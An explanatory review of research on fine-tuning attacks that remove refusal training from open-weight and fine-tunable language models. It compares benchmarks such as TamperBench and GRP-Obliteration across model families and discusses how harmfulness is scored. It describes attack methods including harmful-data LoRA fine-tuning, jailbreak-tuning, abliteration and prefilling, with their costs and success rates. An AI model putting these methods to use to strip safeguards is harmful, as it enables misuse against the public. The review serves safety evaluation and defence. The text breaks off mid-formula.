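# Which language models and safety training methods best resist fine-tuning attacks

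## What a fine-tuning attack is and how resistance to it is measured

A fine-tuning attack trains a language model further so that it complies with harmful requests its developer had trained it to refuse. The attacker often needs only a small set of example conversations in which the assistant answers where it should have refused, and does not have to teach the model much about the harmful subject. Researchers have published such attacks since 2023, along with dozens of defences. Which models and kinds of safety training resist these attacks best depends a good deal on what counts as resistance.

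### Refusal training and fine-tuning

Developers make a chat model in two stages. The first, pretraining, adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers, also called weights) until it predicts the next word well across a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly. In the second stage, developers turn the base model into an instruct model by training it on demonstrations of good answers, and usually also on judgements about which of two answers is better. This stage includes refusal training, which rewards the model for refusing harmful requests.

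Fine-tuning carries on from there with new data. Someone who starts from parameters θ looks for a change Δθ that minimises

−Σ log p(answer | request; θ + Δθ)

summed over the training examples. In words, the training makes the supplied answers more probable. If the supplied answers are harmful, it makes harmful answers more probable, and the effect spreads to harmful requests that were not in the data.

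Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that pretrained models already have broad knowledge relevant to many harmful tasks, so fine-tuning often removes the refusal and adds little new ability. On this account, a few examples are enough because removing the refusal takes little training.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) makes fine-tuning cheap by training far fewer parameters. It freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W, so that a layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 parameters, while full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter, would train nearly 17 million. The added matrices make a small file that people can share and attach to the model.

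### Who controls the training

An attacker with an open-weight model's weights can train it on any data with any method, edit it directly, and try again as often as the budget allows. The developer cannot see any of this or recall the model, so the developer has to build in any protection before release.

A customer of a fine-tuning service has much less control than someone who has the model's weights. The customer uploads a dataset, the developer runs the training on its own machines, and the customer can use the resulting model but never gets its weights. The developer can screen the data, mix in examples of refusals, or test the model before handing it over. A closed model may therefore look resistant because its developer screens well, even if its refusals are as fragile as those of other models.

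*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite that puts Llama, Qwen and Mistral models through the same nine attacks, separates malicious tampering from accidental tampering. Tampering is accidental when a developer fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally weakens its refusals. Two common explanations are that the model partly forgets its safety training and that training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness. Accidental tampering usually has a smaller effect than malicious tampering.

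### The first results, from 2023

Three papers from October 2023 established that fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's paid service, and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, using its weights directly. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 cost less than $0.20, and OpenAI's screening at the time did not stop it. Training GPT-3.5 for longer on ten examples that contained no harmful text and taught only obedience worked nearly as well.

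The same paper contains the standard evidence that fine-tuning can weaken safety training by accident. After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular and harmless instruction dataset, the share of harmful requests whose responses received the worst possible rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2.

*Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned eight open-weight models from five organisations on 100 harmful examples each. Every model then answered at least 98% of the test questions, which came from categories absent from the fine-tuning examples. Meta had given one of the models, Llama 2 13B Chat, five rounds of safety training on about 100,000 examples, but it answered 93% of the questions after fine-tuning on only 50 harmful examples.

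Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, showed that the largest Llama 2 model's size did not protect it. After they fine-tuned it with LoRA on a single GPU for under $200, it refused only 5 of the 520 harmful requests in a commonly used test set. They withheld their dataset and exact method.

| Paper | Model | Harmful examples | Judge | Requests answered before | Requests answered after |
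|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | GPT-4, top score only | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | GPT-4, top score only | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 10 | GPT-4, top score only | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 100 | GPT-4, top score only | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 100 | Phrase rules, then a check by hand | 0.0% | 98.5% |
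| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2 70B Chat | Withheld | Phrase matching plus a human reader | 5.0% | 99.4% |

These models are now old, and none had safety training designed to survive fine-tuning. The numbers are a baseline for judging later defences but are only weak evidence about current models.

### Models distributed with their refusals removed

Attackers who have a model's weights can now also remove its refusals without further training, using a method called abliteration. The method takes the average difference between the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests as the "refusal direction", then alters the weights so that the model can no longer use it. A defence that stops only fine-tuning therefore leaves attackers an easy alternative.

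The resulting models are shared openly. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, a November report for the publication Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. The site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others stayed up. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the site listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, and new tools let anyone with a laptop costing about $400 abliterate a model.

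Such counts can be compared over time only if they use the same definition, and only the comparison with 2024 does. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) had already put the number of models without safeguards at about 7,000 in November 2025, but it used different search terms. A tag is also only the uploader's description, so it doesn't establish that the model works or that anybody uses it. There is some separate evidence of use from January 2026, when the Reuters story *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (Vicens, 2026) reported that researchers had found guardrails removed in hundreds of running copies of open models.

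Edited models are also sold commercially. The Taiwanese article *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (商傳媒, 2026) describes a start-up named Abliteration that sells an edited version of GLM-5.3 for work such as offensive hacking. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in August 2026. Abliteration says its version keeps the model's reasoning and coding ability.

The stakes rise as the models people can download get better. The CBS News explainer *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, updated in October 2026, linked China's embrace of open-weight models to a narrowing capability gap with the United States.

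### Scoring an attacked model

The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the attacked model answers harmfully, according to a judge. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. The rate also depends on how many tries each request gets. If a single try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 90 tries is about 60%. For example, Kuo and colleagues report that abliteration succeeded on 97% of one set of requests for an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B model, but they count a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the edit worked on it.

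A success rate treats a vague, useless reply and a detailed one alike, provided both pass the judge. The harmfulness score is an attempt to do better. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, have a language model rate each response and compute

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 1 to 5 before rescaling to between 0 and 1. A refusal scores 0. A compliant answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness becomes (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63.

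To check the score, five people rated 1,361 responses, mostly to prompts designed to trick models. Compared with their ratings, searching for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The GPT-4 judge from the 2023 fine-tuning paper by Qi and colleagues overstated it by 0.21, and the new score by 0.01. These errors may well be smaller for fine-tuned models, because trick prompts tend to garble the answers and fine-tuning doesn't necessarily do that.

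Even a good harmfulness score may not reflect the damage an attack does to a model's capabilities, because a confident, detailed answer can look specific and convincing even when it is wrong. Suppose a model refuses nearly every harmful request and scores 60% on a four-option exam, where guessing gives 25%. Attack A makes it comply with all 100 test requests but lowers its exam score to 27%. Attack B makes it comply with only 80 but lowers the exam score only to 58%. Attack A is the worse threat by compliance alone, but a model that barely beats guessing is useless to somebody who wants working malicious code, while attack B gives them a competent assistant for most requests.

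A utility limit therefore sets the largest loss of general ability at which an attack still counts as successful. Hossain and colleagues set it at a 10% relative drop on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. In the invented example the floor would be 54%, so B counts as successful and A does not. In a real case, when the team maximised harmfulness with no limit, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The 10% figure is a convention, and a looser limit raises the harmfulness scores by admitting attacks that do more damage to general ability.

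Measured resistance depends as much on the attacker's effort as on the metric. In an adaptive attack, the attacker chooses the method, settings or length with knowledge of the defence. A defence can withstand the training recipe its developers tried but fail against another, so TamperBench searches over 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. Papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but Casper puts the real figure at "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best".

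### Three meanings of "resists best"

Most comparisons treat one model as more resistant than another if it complies with fewer harmful requests after the same attack, within the utility limit. A model's apparent safety before the attack is a poor predictor of this. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Falcon 7B Instruct answered 25.5% of harmful questions before the attack and Llama 2 7B Chat answered none. After the attack, they answered 99.0% and 98.5% respectively.

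Resistance can also mean that the attacker needs more harmful examples or more training steps to get the same result. Whether larger models need fewer examples is a question about this kind of resistance. In the table above, Llama 2 looks far more resistant than GPT-3.5 with ten examples, but with 50 the gap shrinks to about seven points (80.3% against 87.0%). Even the gap at ten examples is weak evidence about the models themselves, because OpenAI's service and the researchers' own setup trained them differently. How much the need for extra examples hinders an attack also depends on the attacker. Someone who holds the weights can easily find 50 examples instead of ten, but each example that a customer submits to a fine-tuning service gives the developer another chance to notice.

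Lastly, fine-tuning might remove a model's refusals but also damage its abilities, leaving the attacker with little of use. Some defences aim for this by training the model so that harmful fine-tuning ruins its general performance. Such a defence may count as a success only if the evaluation sets a utility limit, which caps how much ability the model can lose before the attack is considered a failure. The 2023 attacks did little damage to ability, with Llama 2 13B Chat's average across six ability tests going from 55.8 to 55.1.

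### Why scores from different papers do not form a ranking

In the table of 2023 results, Llama 2 7B Chat answered 80.0% of requests in one paper and 98.5% in another, after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples in both. The first figure is the share of responses that GPT-4 gave the maximum score, over 330 requests in 11 categories. The second is the share that phrase rules and a manual check identified as violations, over 200 questions in three categories. The papers also used different training data and lengths of training, so it is impossible to tell how much each difference contributed to the 18.5-point gap. If the figures had come from two different models, a reader could have mistaken the gap for clear evidence that one was more resistant.

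Changing only the judge can reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that work through the prompt, without fine-tuning, but the same problem applies to fine-tuning attacks. Translating harmful requests into rarely used languages had the highest success rate of eight attacks, 96.0%, when judged by a phrase list, and the lowest, 2.7%, when judged by a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions. On one of the models, 31 of 50 selected responses had merely translated the request back into English. Changing the number and arrangement of tries also reversed the order of two other attacks. One led by 32 points under the original rules and trailed by 50 under the new ones.

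Papers on defences have the same problem. Hossain and colleagues compared the evaluations behind four well-known defences and found no shared standard for either safety or ability. To rank models, researchers need to use the same attacks, judge, test questions and utility limit for every model, and spend the same effort tuning each attack. The ranking then applies only to those attacks.

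## Llama, Qwen and Mistral models under the same nine attacks

TamperBench comes closest to meeting those conditions for small open-weight models. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters (8B) against the same nine attacks, using the same test questions, grader and utility limit. They published a first version in February 2026 and a revised one, with stronger attacks, in August. In the revised results, the undefended Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7B to 8B score almost the same. Scores differ more between base and instruct models, and the difference runs in opposite directions in the Llama and Qwen families.

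### The models, the attacks and the search

Sixteen of the 21 models are the ordinary base and instruct releases of Meta's Llama 3 (1B, 3B and 8B), Alibaba's Qwen3 (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B) and Mistral 7B. The other five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that researchers had hardened against attack. Meta gave Llama substantial safety training, but the details of Qwen's and Mistral's safety training are unknown, so differences between the families can't be attributed to a particular training method.

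Two of the nine attacks train the model on harmless passages from books, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA, to imitate accidental tampering. Three train it on undisguised harmful requests and answers, one with full fine-tuning, one with LoRA, and one on a French translation of the same material. Another three use jailbreak-tuning, which attaches a fixed phrase or framing to the harmful training examples so that the model learns to comply when that phrase or framing appears again. The ninth, an embedding attack, optimises a short sequence of artificial input vectors until the model answers, without changing the model's weights.

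The team ran each of the eight training attacks 40 times on each of the 21 models, for a total of 6,720 runs. Search software chose the settings for each run based on earlier results, aiming for the highest harmfulness score on the 313 StrongREJECT requests. The team did not use this search for the embedding attack, because a single run requires seven or eight times the resources of a fine-tuning run.

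The utility limit enters only after the search. The team discards every run that lost more than 10% of the model's original MMLU-Pro accuracy and keeps the most harmful of the rest. For a model m and an attack a, the result is

h(m, a) = the highest harmfulness score among runs with accuracy ≥ 0.9 × original accuracy

The first summary figure, the worst-case score, is the largest h(m, a) over all nine attacks. The second is the mean of h(m, a) over the seven malicious attacks, excluding the two harmless ones. If one malicious attack brings a model to 0.90 and the other six bring it to 0.30, its worst-case score is 0.90 and its average is about 0.39.

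For an open-weight model, the worst case matters more than the average, since anyone with the weights can try attack after attack and keep the one that works. A low average means that an attacker will probably waste some computing time before finding a good method. The average also depends on the choice of attacks. Three of the malicious ones are variants of jailbreak-tuning, so a model's weakness to that method counts three times.

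### Almost level at 7B to 8B

In the August results, every model's worst case exceeds 0.74. The undefended 7–8B models have worst cases between 0.86 and 0.90 and averages between 0.82 and 0.85. A model that refuses nothing scores 0.86 if its answers earn about 4.4 out of 5 for being specific and convincing.

The February version had shown more of a spread.

| Model | Average over malicious attacks | Worst case |
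|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base, February | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, February | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B base, February | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-8B instruct, February | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| All undefended 7–8B models, August | 0.82–0.85 | 0.86–0.90 |

Between the two versions, the team raised the number of harmful examples in the two direct English-language attacks from 64 to 1,350 and allowed longer training. They also raised the harmful share of jailbreak-tuning's training examples from 2% in February to 100% in August. The lower share imitated an attacker hiding from a fine-tuning service's screening, which someone who holds the weights doesn't face. A separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct suggests that the amount of data alone accounts for part of the rise. Going from 64 to 3,000 harmful examples increased the best LoRA attacks' scores from about 0.63 to about 0.70, with similar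 general ability.

The four Llama and Qwen models' scores differed by up to 0.13 under the weaker February attacks, but by at most 0.03 under the stronger ones. The earlier gaps may have reflected how quickly each model can be compromised, a difference that disappears once the attacker supplies enough data. Scores near the top of the scale may also have little room to differ. The worst-case score for the Qwen3-8B base model had already reached 0.91 in February and rose no higher under the stronger attacks, which suggests some ceiling effect. Both explanations could be true, and neither is reassuring for developers who release weights, because 1,350 examples is a small dataset.

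### Which attacks did most damage

Jailbreak-tuning typically raised harmfulness the most while keeping the model useful. This was true even in the February results, where 98% of its training data was harmless, so it is a concern for fine-tuning services as well. In the same results, LoRA made 14 of the 21 models at least as harmful as full fine-tuning on the same harmful data did. It also used less computation and left general ability comparable or better, so an attacker gains little from full fine-tuning.

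Training in French did about as much damage as training in English, although the test requests were in English. A developer who hardened a model only against English training data would leave it vulnerable to this attack. The embedding attack did comparatively little damage to the 7–8B models.

The two harmless attacks usually raised harmfulness too, but by less. In February, the families differed most on these two attacks. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.34 over the two, and the Llama-3-8B models averaged 0.41 to 0.62. These figures overstate the harmfulness a careless developer should expect, because the search looked for the most harmful result here too, and each score comes from the worst of 40 attempts.

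A separate experiment better represents how ordinary fine-tuning might weaken a model's safety by accident. In an appendix, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports fine-tuning three models once each, with the same recipe, on Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset. On a different set of harmful requests from TamperBench's, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then scored 0.30, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 0.20 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 0.22. The Qwen models held up better, as in TamperBench, but they are larger and a generation older than Qwen3-8B, so size or generation could explain the gap as easily as the developer could. The evidence that Qwen models hold up better under harmless fine-tuning is suggestive at best, and it doesn't carry over to deliberate attacks.

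### Qwen3-8B with and without the utility limit

Qwen3-8B answers 59% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before any attack, so the limit requires an attacked version to score at least 53%. Under this limit, Qwen3-8B's average over the malicious attacks is in the same 0.82–0.85 range as the other 7–8B models. These attacked models comply with most requests and keep nearly all of their measured ability.

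Without the limit, the selected run is the one with the highest harmfulness score. For full fine-tuning on harmful data, that run scores 18% on MMLU-Pro, a loss of about 41 points. Blind guessing would score roughly 10%, because the test offers up to ten options per question.

The August version compares average harmfulness, as scored by a single grader, when attacks may reduce a model's ability by up to 10%, by up to 20%, or by any amount. Removing the limit often gave the highest harmfulness, but with an even larger loss of ability. In the February version, raising the limit from 10% to 20% produced double-digit increases in harmfulness for Qwen3 at 1.7B, 4B and 8B. So some of Qwen3's apparent resistance in February came from excluding attacks that worked but reduced ability by slightly more than the limit allowed.

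The design of the search may further overstate how well such models resist attack. The search optimises only for harmfulness, and the limit on lost ability is applied afterwards, so it can use many of its 40 runs on settings that wreck the model. Those runs are discarded, which leaves fewer candidate attacks. A search that penalised lost ability from the start might find stronger attacks on the models whose ability is easiest to damage.

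The limit is also noisy, because February's accuracy scores came from a sample of 140 questions. At that sample size, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 59% has a standard error of about four points. The limit allows a drop of only about six points, so some runs will pass or fail by chance.

MMLU-Pro is also an imperfect stand-in for the abilities an attacker wants. In the August version, the team compared it with other tests across 48 model-attack pairs. MMLU-Pro fell by 10% or more in 28 of them, and in at least 79% of those cases, scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding fell too. WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, tended to fall less, and LAB-Bench, a test of skills used in biology research, showed no correlation with MMLU-Pro. The limit is therefore good at excluding broken models, but a run that fails it could still leave much of a model's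 hazardous knowledge in place.

### Base and instruct models

In August, the Qwen3 instruct models resisted the malicious attacks better than their base models at all four sizes, as might be expected, since only the instruct models have had refusal training. At 4B, the instruct model averaged 0.76 over these attacks, compared with 0.84 for the base model.

Llama 3 shows the reverse, with instruct models ending up more harmful than base models after the attacks, most clearly at 1B and 3B. At 8B, the February averages were 0.77 for the instruct model and 0.70 for the base model, while the August range is so narrow that the gap could be at most 0.03.

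The harmfulness score multiplies willingness by answer quality, so models that behave differently can get the same score. A model that refuses 10% of requests and answers the rest at a quality of 0.84 scores about 0.76, as does a model that answers every request at a quality of 0.76. Some safety training has survived the attack in the first model, while the second just gives weaker answers.

The sub-scores show that, after an attack, the Llama base and instruct models refuse at similar rates, and the instruct models score higher because their answers are better. Fine-tuning has removed the refusals but not the skill at following instructions, which the attacker can now use. The Qwen3 instruct models refuse more often than the base models after the attack and also give poorer answers to harmful requests. Of these differences, only Qwen3's additional refusals are evidence that safety training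 survived.

The team also read ten responses per model and condition and sorted them by form. The table groups their categories. "Neither" covers incoherent text and responses that continue the user's request instead of answering it.

| Model | Before: replied | Before: refused | Before: neither | After LoRA attack: replied | After: refused | After: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
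| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B base | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B base | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B instruct | 0 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

The Llama-3-8B rows show that the base model scored lower because three of its nine recorded responses after the attack never answered the question. This isn't a safeguard, since a little more training on the question-and-answer format would probably fix it. The attacked Qwen3-4B instruct model still refused twice, while its base model never refused. Ten responses are too few to estimate rates, and the categories describe the form of a reply rather than its usefulness, but the pattern agrees with the sub-scores.

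It is unclear why refusals survive better in Qwen3 than in Llama 3. Alibaba has not published enough detail about its training process to explain the difference, and the two families differ in many ways besides refusal training. A useful next experiment would be to apply two kinds of refusal training to the same base model and attack both versions.

### Mistral's high starting point

Mistral-7B-Instruct scores 0.64 before any attack. Its worst score after an attack is in the same 0.86–0.90 range as the other models of its size, so tampering adds only 0.22 to 0.26. Ranking models by how much their scores rise would therefore make Mistral look resistant only because it had so little safety to lose.

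A ranking by the final score has the opposite weakness, because it can make a model that was already harmful look unusually susceptible to fine-tuning. In February, Mistral-7B-Instruct had one of the highest worst-case scores, 0.89, but much of that harmfulness was there before the attacks. An attacker can use the final score to predict what the tampered model will do, and a developer can use the starting score to judge how well the original safety training worked. Susceptibility is the increase from the starting score to the final one, and Mistral started too high for that increase to reveal much.

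The base model's starting score, 0.33 in February, was lower than the instruct model's mainly because the base model followed instructions badly. Four of its ten hand-sorted responses were incoherent and only one was a refusal, so the lower score doesn't mean that it was safer.

### Do the gaps survive a change of grader?

Two graders scored the attacked models in the August version. The main results use OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which follows the StrongREJECT instructions. The second grader is Gemma 2B, a small Google model that Souly and colleagues had trained on about 15,000 responses labelled by the first method. Both sets of scores show the same broad pattern, but the gap between Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct differs. The models, attacks and questions are the same, so the difference comes from the grading.

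That matters because the gap is so small, at most 0.03 on the GPT-4o-mini scores. When Souly and colleagues compared both graders with human ratings, GPT-4o-mini scored responses 0.012 too high on average and Gemma 0.023 too low, a difference of 0.035 on the same material. The typical error on a single response was much larger, 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.24 for Gemma, among responses that people had rated as at least slightly harmful, which include nearly all the responses of a successfully attacked model.

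Errors like these can distort a comparison if they differ from one model to the next, perhaps because one model writes longer answers or adds more warnings. Random errors mostly cancel over 313 requests, and an error of 0.02 in the same direction for every model doesn't change the gaps between them.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four other automatic judges with human labels, gives some reason to worry about this. One judge correctly labelled 45% of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to plain harmful requests and 58% of those from a 27B Gemma model. A judge's accuracy can therefore shift by 13 points with the model it is judging, and a far smaller shift would be enough to create or erase a gap of 0.03. The study doesn't show that TamperBench's graders are near chance, because it included no fine-tuned models and its accuracies are low partly because of how the answers were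 sampled. The sample contained only responses that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT grader had marked as harmful, which removed the easy refusals.

Chance in training also adds noise to the scores. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated the same fine-tuning on harmless data five times, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples. The widest spread was for a 1B Llama model, whose harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Taking the best of 40 runs, as TamperBench does, should reduce this noise for strong attacks, because many of the runs score close to the best one. Nobody has repeated the whole search with new seeds to see how much the final scores change.

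On this evidence, the differences between the 7–8B families are too small to rank Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. In February, Hossain and colleagues also said the gaps were often small and that it was uncertain whether they were statistically significant.

The gap between Qwen3's base and instruct models is better supported. At 4B it is 0.08, with a standard error of at most about 0.03 from the choice of 313 requests alone. The instruct model has the lower average at all four sizes, which would happen one time in 16 if the direction at each size were a coin toss. Both graders agree on the direction at every size, but this is limited extra evidence because one grader was trained on the other's labels. The effect is probably real but modest, and an instruct model that averages 0.76 under attack has still lost most of its protection.

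### Which models are missing

TamperBench covers models from three developers. It doesn't include Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss, DeepSeek's models or Z.ai's GLM, so its results don't show whether any of them would resist the same attacks better.

The 21 models are also small and no longer recent. All of them would run on a single graphics card, and the August version adds only a few runs at 32B and 70B. The University of Waterloo's press release for that version, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, presents the 21 as leading open-weight models, which may fairly describe what many people download. Alibaba has since replaced Qwen3, and another 2026 tampering study, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, already uses Qwen3.5-9B. If Alibaba changed its refusal training between the two generations, the one pattern in TamperBench that looks like safety training surviving the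 attacks may not hold for the models people now use.

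## Gemma, gpt-oss and other families in separate comparisons

Other researchers have tested some of the families that Hossain and colleagues left out, including Gemma and gpt-oss. Three comparisons from 2026 cover a wider range of developers, but their rankings differ. In the largest, the ranking changes with the attack.

### Six families under the same attack

The widest comparison is Microsoft's *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which attacked fifteen instruct and reasoning models of 7B to 20B from six families: OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral's Ministral 3 and DeepSeek's distillations. The distillations are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further to reason like its much larger R1 model, so their results are weak evidence about DeepSeek's own large models.

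The attack uses reinforcement learning to favour the answers that another language model grades as most compliant, harmful and detailed. The main version trains on a set of harmful requests, and another version, which needs fewer resources, trains on just one. For comparison, the team downloaded a publicly shared abliterated version of each model.

They measured attack success rates on five sets of harmful requests. The table averages each model's five rates, then averages those results within each model family.

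| Family (number of models) | Before | Main attack | One-request attack | Abliterated version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (1) | 3% | 80% | 84% | 76% |
| DeepSeek distillations (3) | 51% | 83% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen (4) | 14% | 84% | 83% | 90% |
| Gemma (2) | 11% | 85% | 78% | 83% |
| Llama (1) | 11% | 85% | 90% | 61% |
| Ministral 3 (4) | 22% | 88% | 85% | 63% |

After the main attack, the most and least resistant families differed by only about seven percentage points, but models within a family can differ more. The 8B Ministral instruct model ended at 92% and the 8B Ministral reasoning model at 78%, the highest and lowest rates of the fifteen models.

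The ranking also depends on the training requests. With one request instead of many, Gemma becomes the most resistant family and Llama the least, while gpt-oss falls from first to fourth. The team reports a single run of each attack on each model, so some of these changes in rank could be due to chance. Either way, a lead of two or three points under one version of the attack is poor evidence that a family is more resistant.

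### gpt-oss-20B and the cost in ability

Before the attack, gpt-oss-20B refused almost all requests. At most 0.2% of requests succeeded in four of the five request sets, and 13% succeeded in Sorry-Bench, a broader set that includes some milder requests. After the main attack, success rates ranged from 61% to 91%.

The one-request attack raised the Sorry-Bench figure to 93%. The training request concerned one fairly mild kind of harm, yet the model then complied with at least 60% of the requests in each of 44 categories. This suggests that the attack weakened something common to all the model's refusals.

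The attack did not damage the model's general ability. Its average score on six tests, including knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, was 58.7% before the main attack and 59.6% after. OpenAI's safety training therefore gave gpt-oss-20B a very low starting rate but little protection against this kind of attack.

A little evidence favours gpt-oss-20B. In a smaller experiment on three models, the team tried a different set of training requests. gpt-oss-20B had the lowest attack success rate with both sets, 78% and 82%, while the ranking of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B reversed. But under the one-request attack, gpt-oss-20B did worse than Gemma 3 12B, with a success rate of 84% compared with 76%.

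Russinovich and colleagues multiply each attack's success rate by the share of ability the model keeps, to penalise attacks that work by breaking the model. The main attack averages 81% on this combined score, the one-request attack 79% and abliteration 69%. Most models lost only a few percent of their ability, but some losses were larger. The main attack cut the 14B Ministral reasoning model's score on a school mathematics test from 54.6% to 35.5%, and the 8B version's from 35.3% to 23.8%.

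Those are losses of about a third, far beyond the 10% limit in TamperBench, though that limit applies to a different test. The 8B reasoning model's low attack success rate of 78% may understate its resistance, because the attacker also gets a model that is worse at mathematics. The same model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 45% to 59%. Training on harmful requests is unlikely to have taught it that much, so the original model probably had trouble with the answer format.

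### Gemma and abliteration

Kuo and colleagues compared Gemma with Llama and Qwen at 1B to 2B parameters. They mainly studied models with added defences, but they also attacked the ordinary instruct versions. They used abliteration and prefilling, neither of which is fine-tuning. Prefilling starts the model's answer with a few compliant words.

| Undefended model, 1–2B | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
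|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 15% | 30% | 68% | 80% |
| Qwen | 30% | 27% | 70% | 68% |
| Gemma | 6% | 20% | 93% | 96% |

Gemma was the safest of the three before any attack and under prefilling, but by far the least safe after abliteration. This may be because Gemma's refusals depend more heavily on a single internal direction, so removing that direction removes nearly all of them. The experiment did not test this explanation, and it used one small model from each family.

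Model size matters about as much as family in this comparison. Abliteration succeeded on 68% of requests for Llama at 1B, 59% at 3B and 85% at 8B. That 26-point range is as wide as the gap between Gemma and Llama in the table. The team tried three edits per layer, which favours the attacker on models with more layers. The attack had 48 chances to succeed on Llama at 1B and 96 at 8B.

The families rank differently among the abliterated models in the Microsoft study. Qwen is the least resistant at 90%, followed by Gemma at 83% and Llama at 61%. Llama is more resistant than Gemma in both studies, but in the other study Qwen is roughly level with Llama.

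Part of the disagreement probably comes from how many edited versions were tried. On AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, abliterated Llama 3.1 8B scored 97% with the best of 96 edits and 71% with the single version that Russinovich and colleagues downloaded. Their abliteration results also depend on how well the downloaded files were made. Both 14B Ministral files were broken, with knowledge scores no better than guessing, so Ministral's apparent resistance to abliteration is partly due to bad editing.

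Resistance to abliteration is a poor guide to resistance to fine-tuning, even for a single model. Using one judge for both attacks, Kuo and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 99% after abliterating the undefended Llama 3.1 8B and 77% after fine-tuning it on data that was 10% harmful. For Gemma, *RefusalGuard* (2026), a paper about a defence, offers some evidence from fine-tuning. It reports that ordinary LoRA training on ten harmful examples caused a similar collapse of refusals in Gemma and Qwen models. Qwen2.5-7B ended with an attack success rate of 72% to 79%.

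### Tuned and fixed attack settings

The Microsoft team tuned the attack's settings for each family. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) instead ran the same fine-tuning attack on defended versions of four open-weight models in *A Few Steps Further*, mainly to study six added defences rather than differences between families.

However, the same settings may not test every model equally hard, because a training speed that quickly removes one model's refusals may be too slow for a second model and may damage a third. A fixed schedule shows how models respond to one recipe. Searching over settings, as TamperBench does with 40 runs per model and attack, comes closer to what a determined attacker could achieve.

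### Scoring the whole course of an attack

A model that withstands 400 steps of harmful training is harder to attack than one that fails after 50, even if both end up equally harmful. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, designed a measure that captures this difference. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps on each of four mixtures of training data, mostly biology text, and tested them every 100 steps. The tamper resistance integral (TRI) is

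TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt

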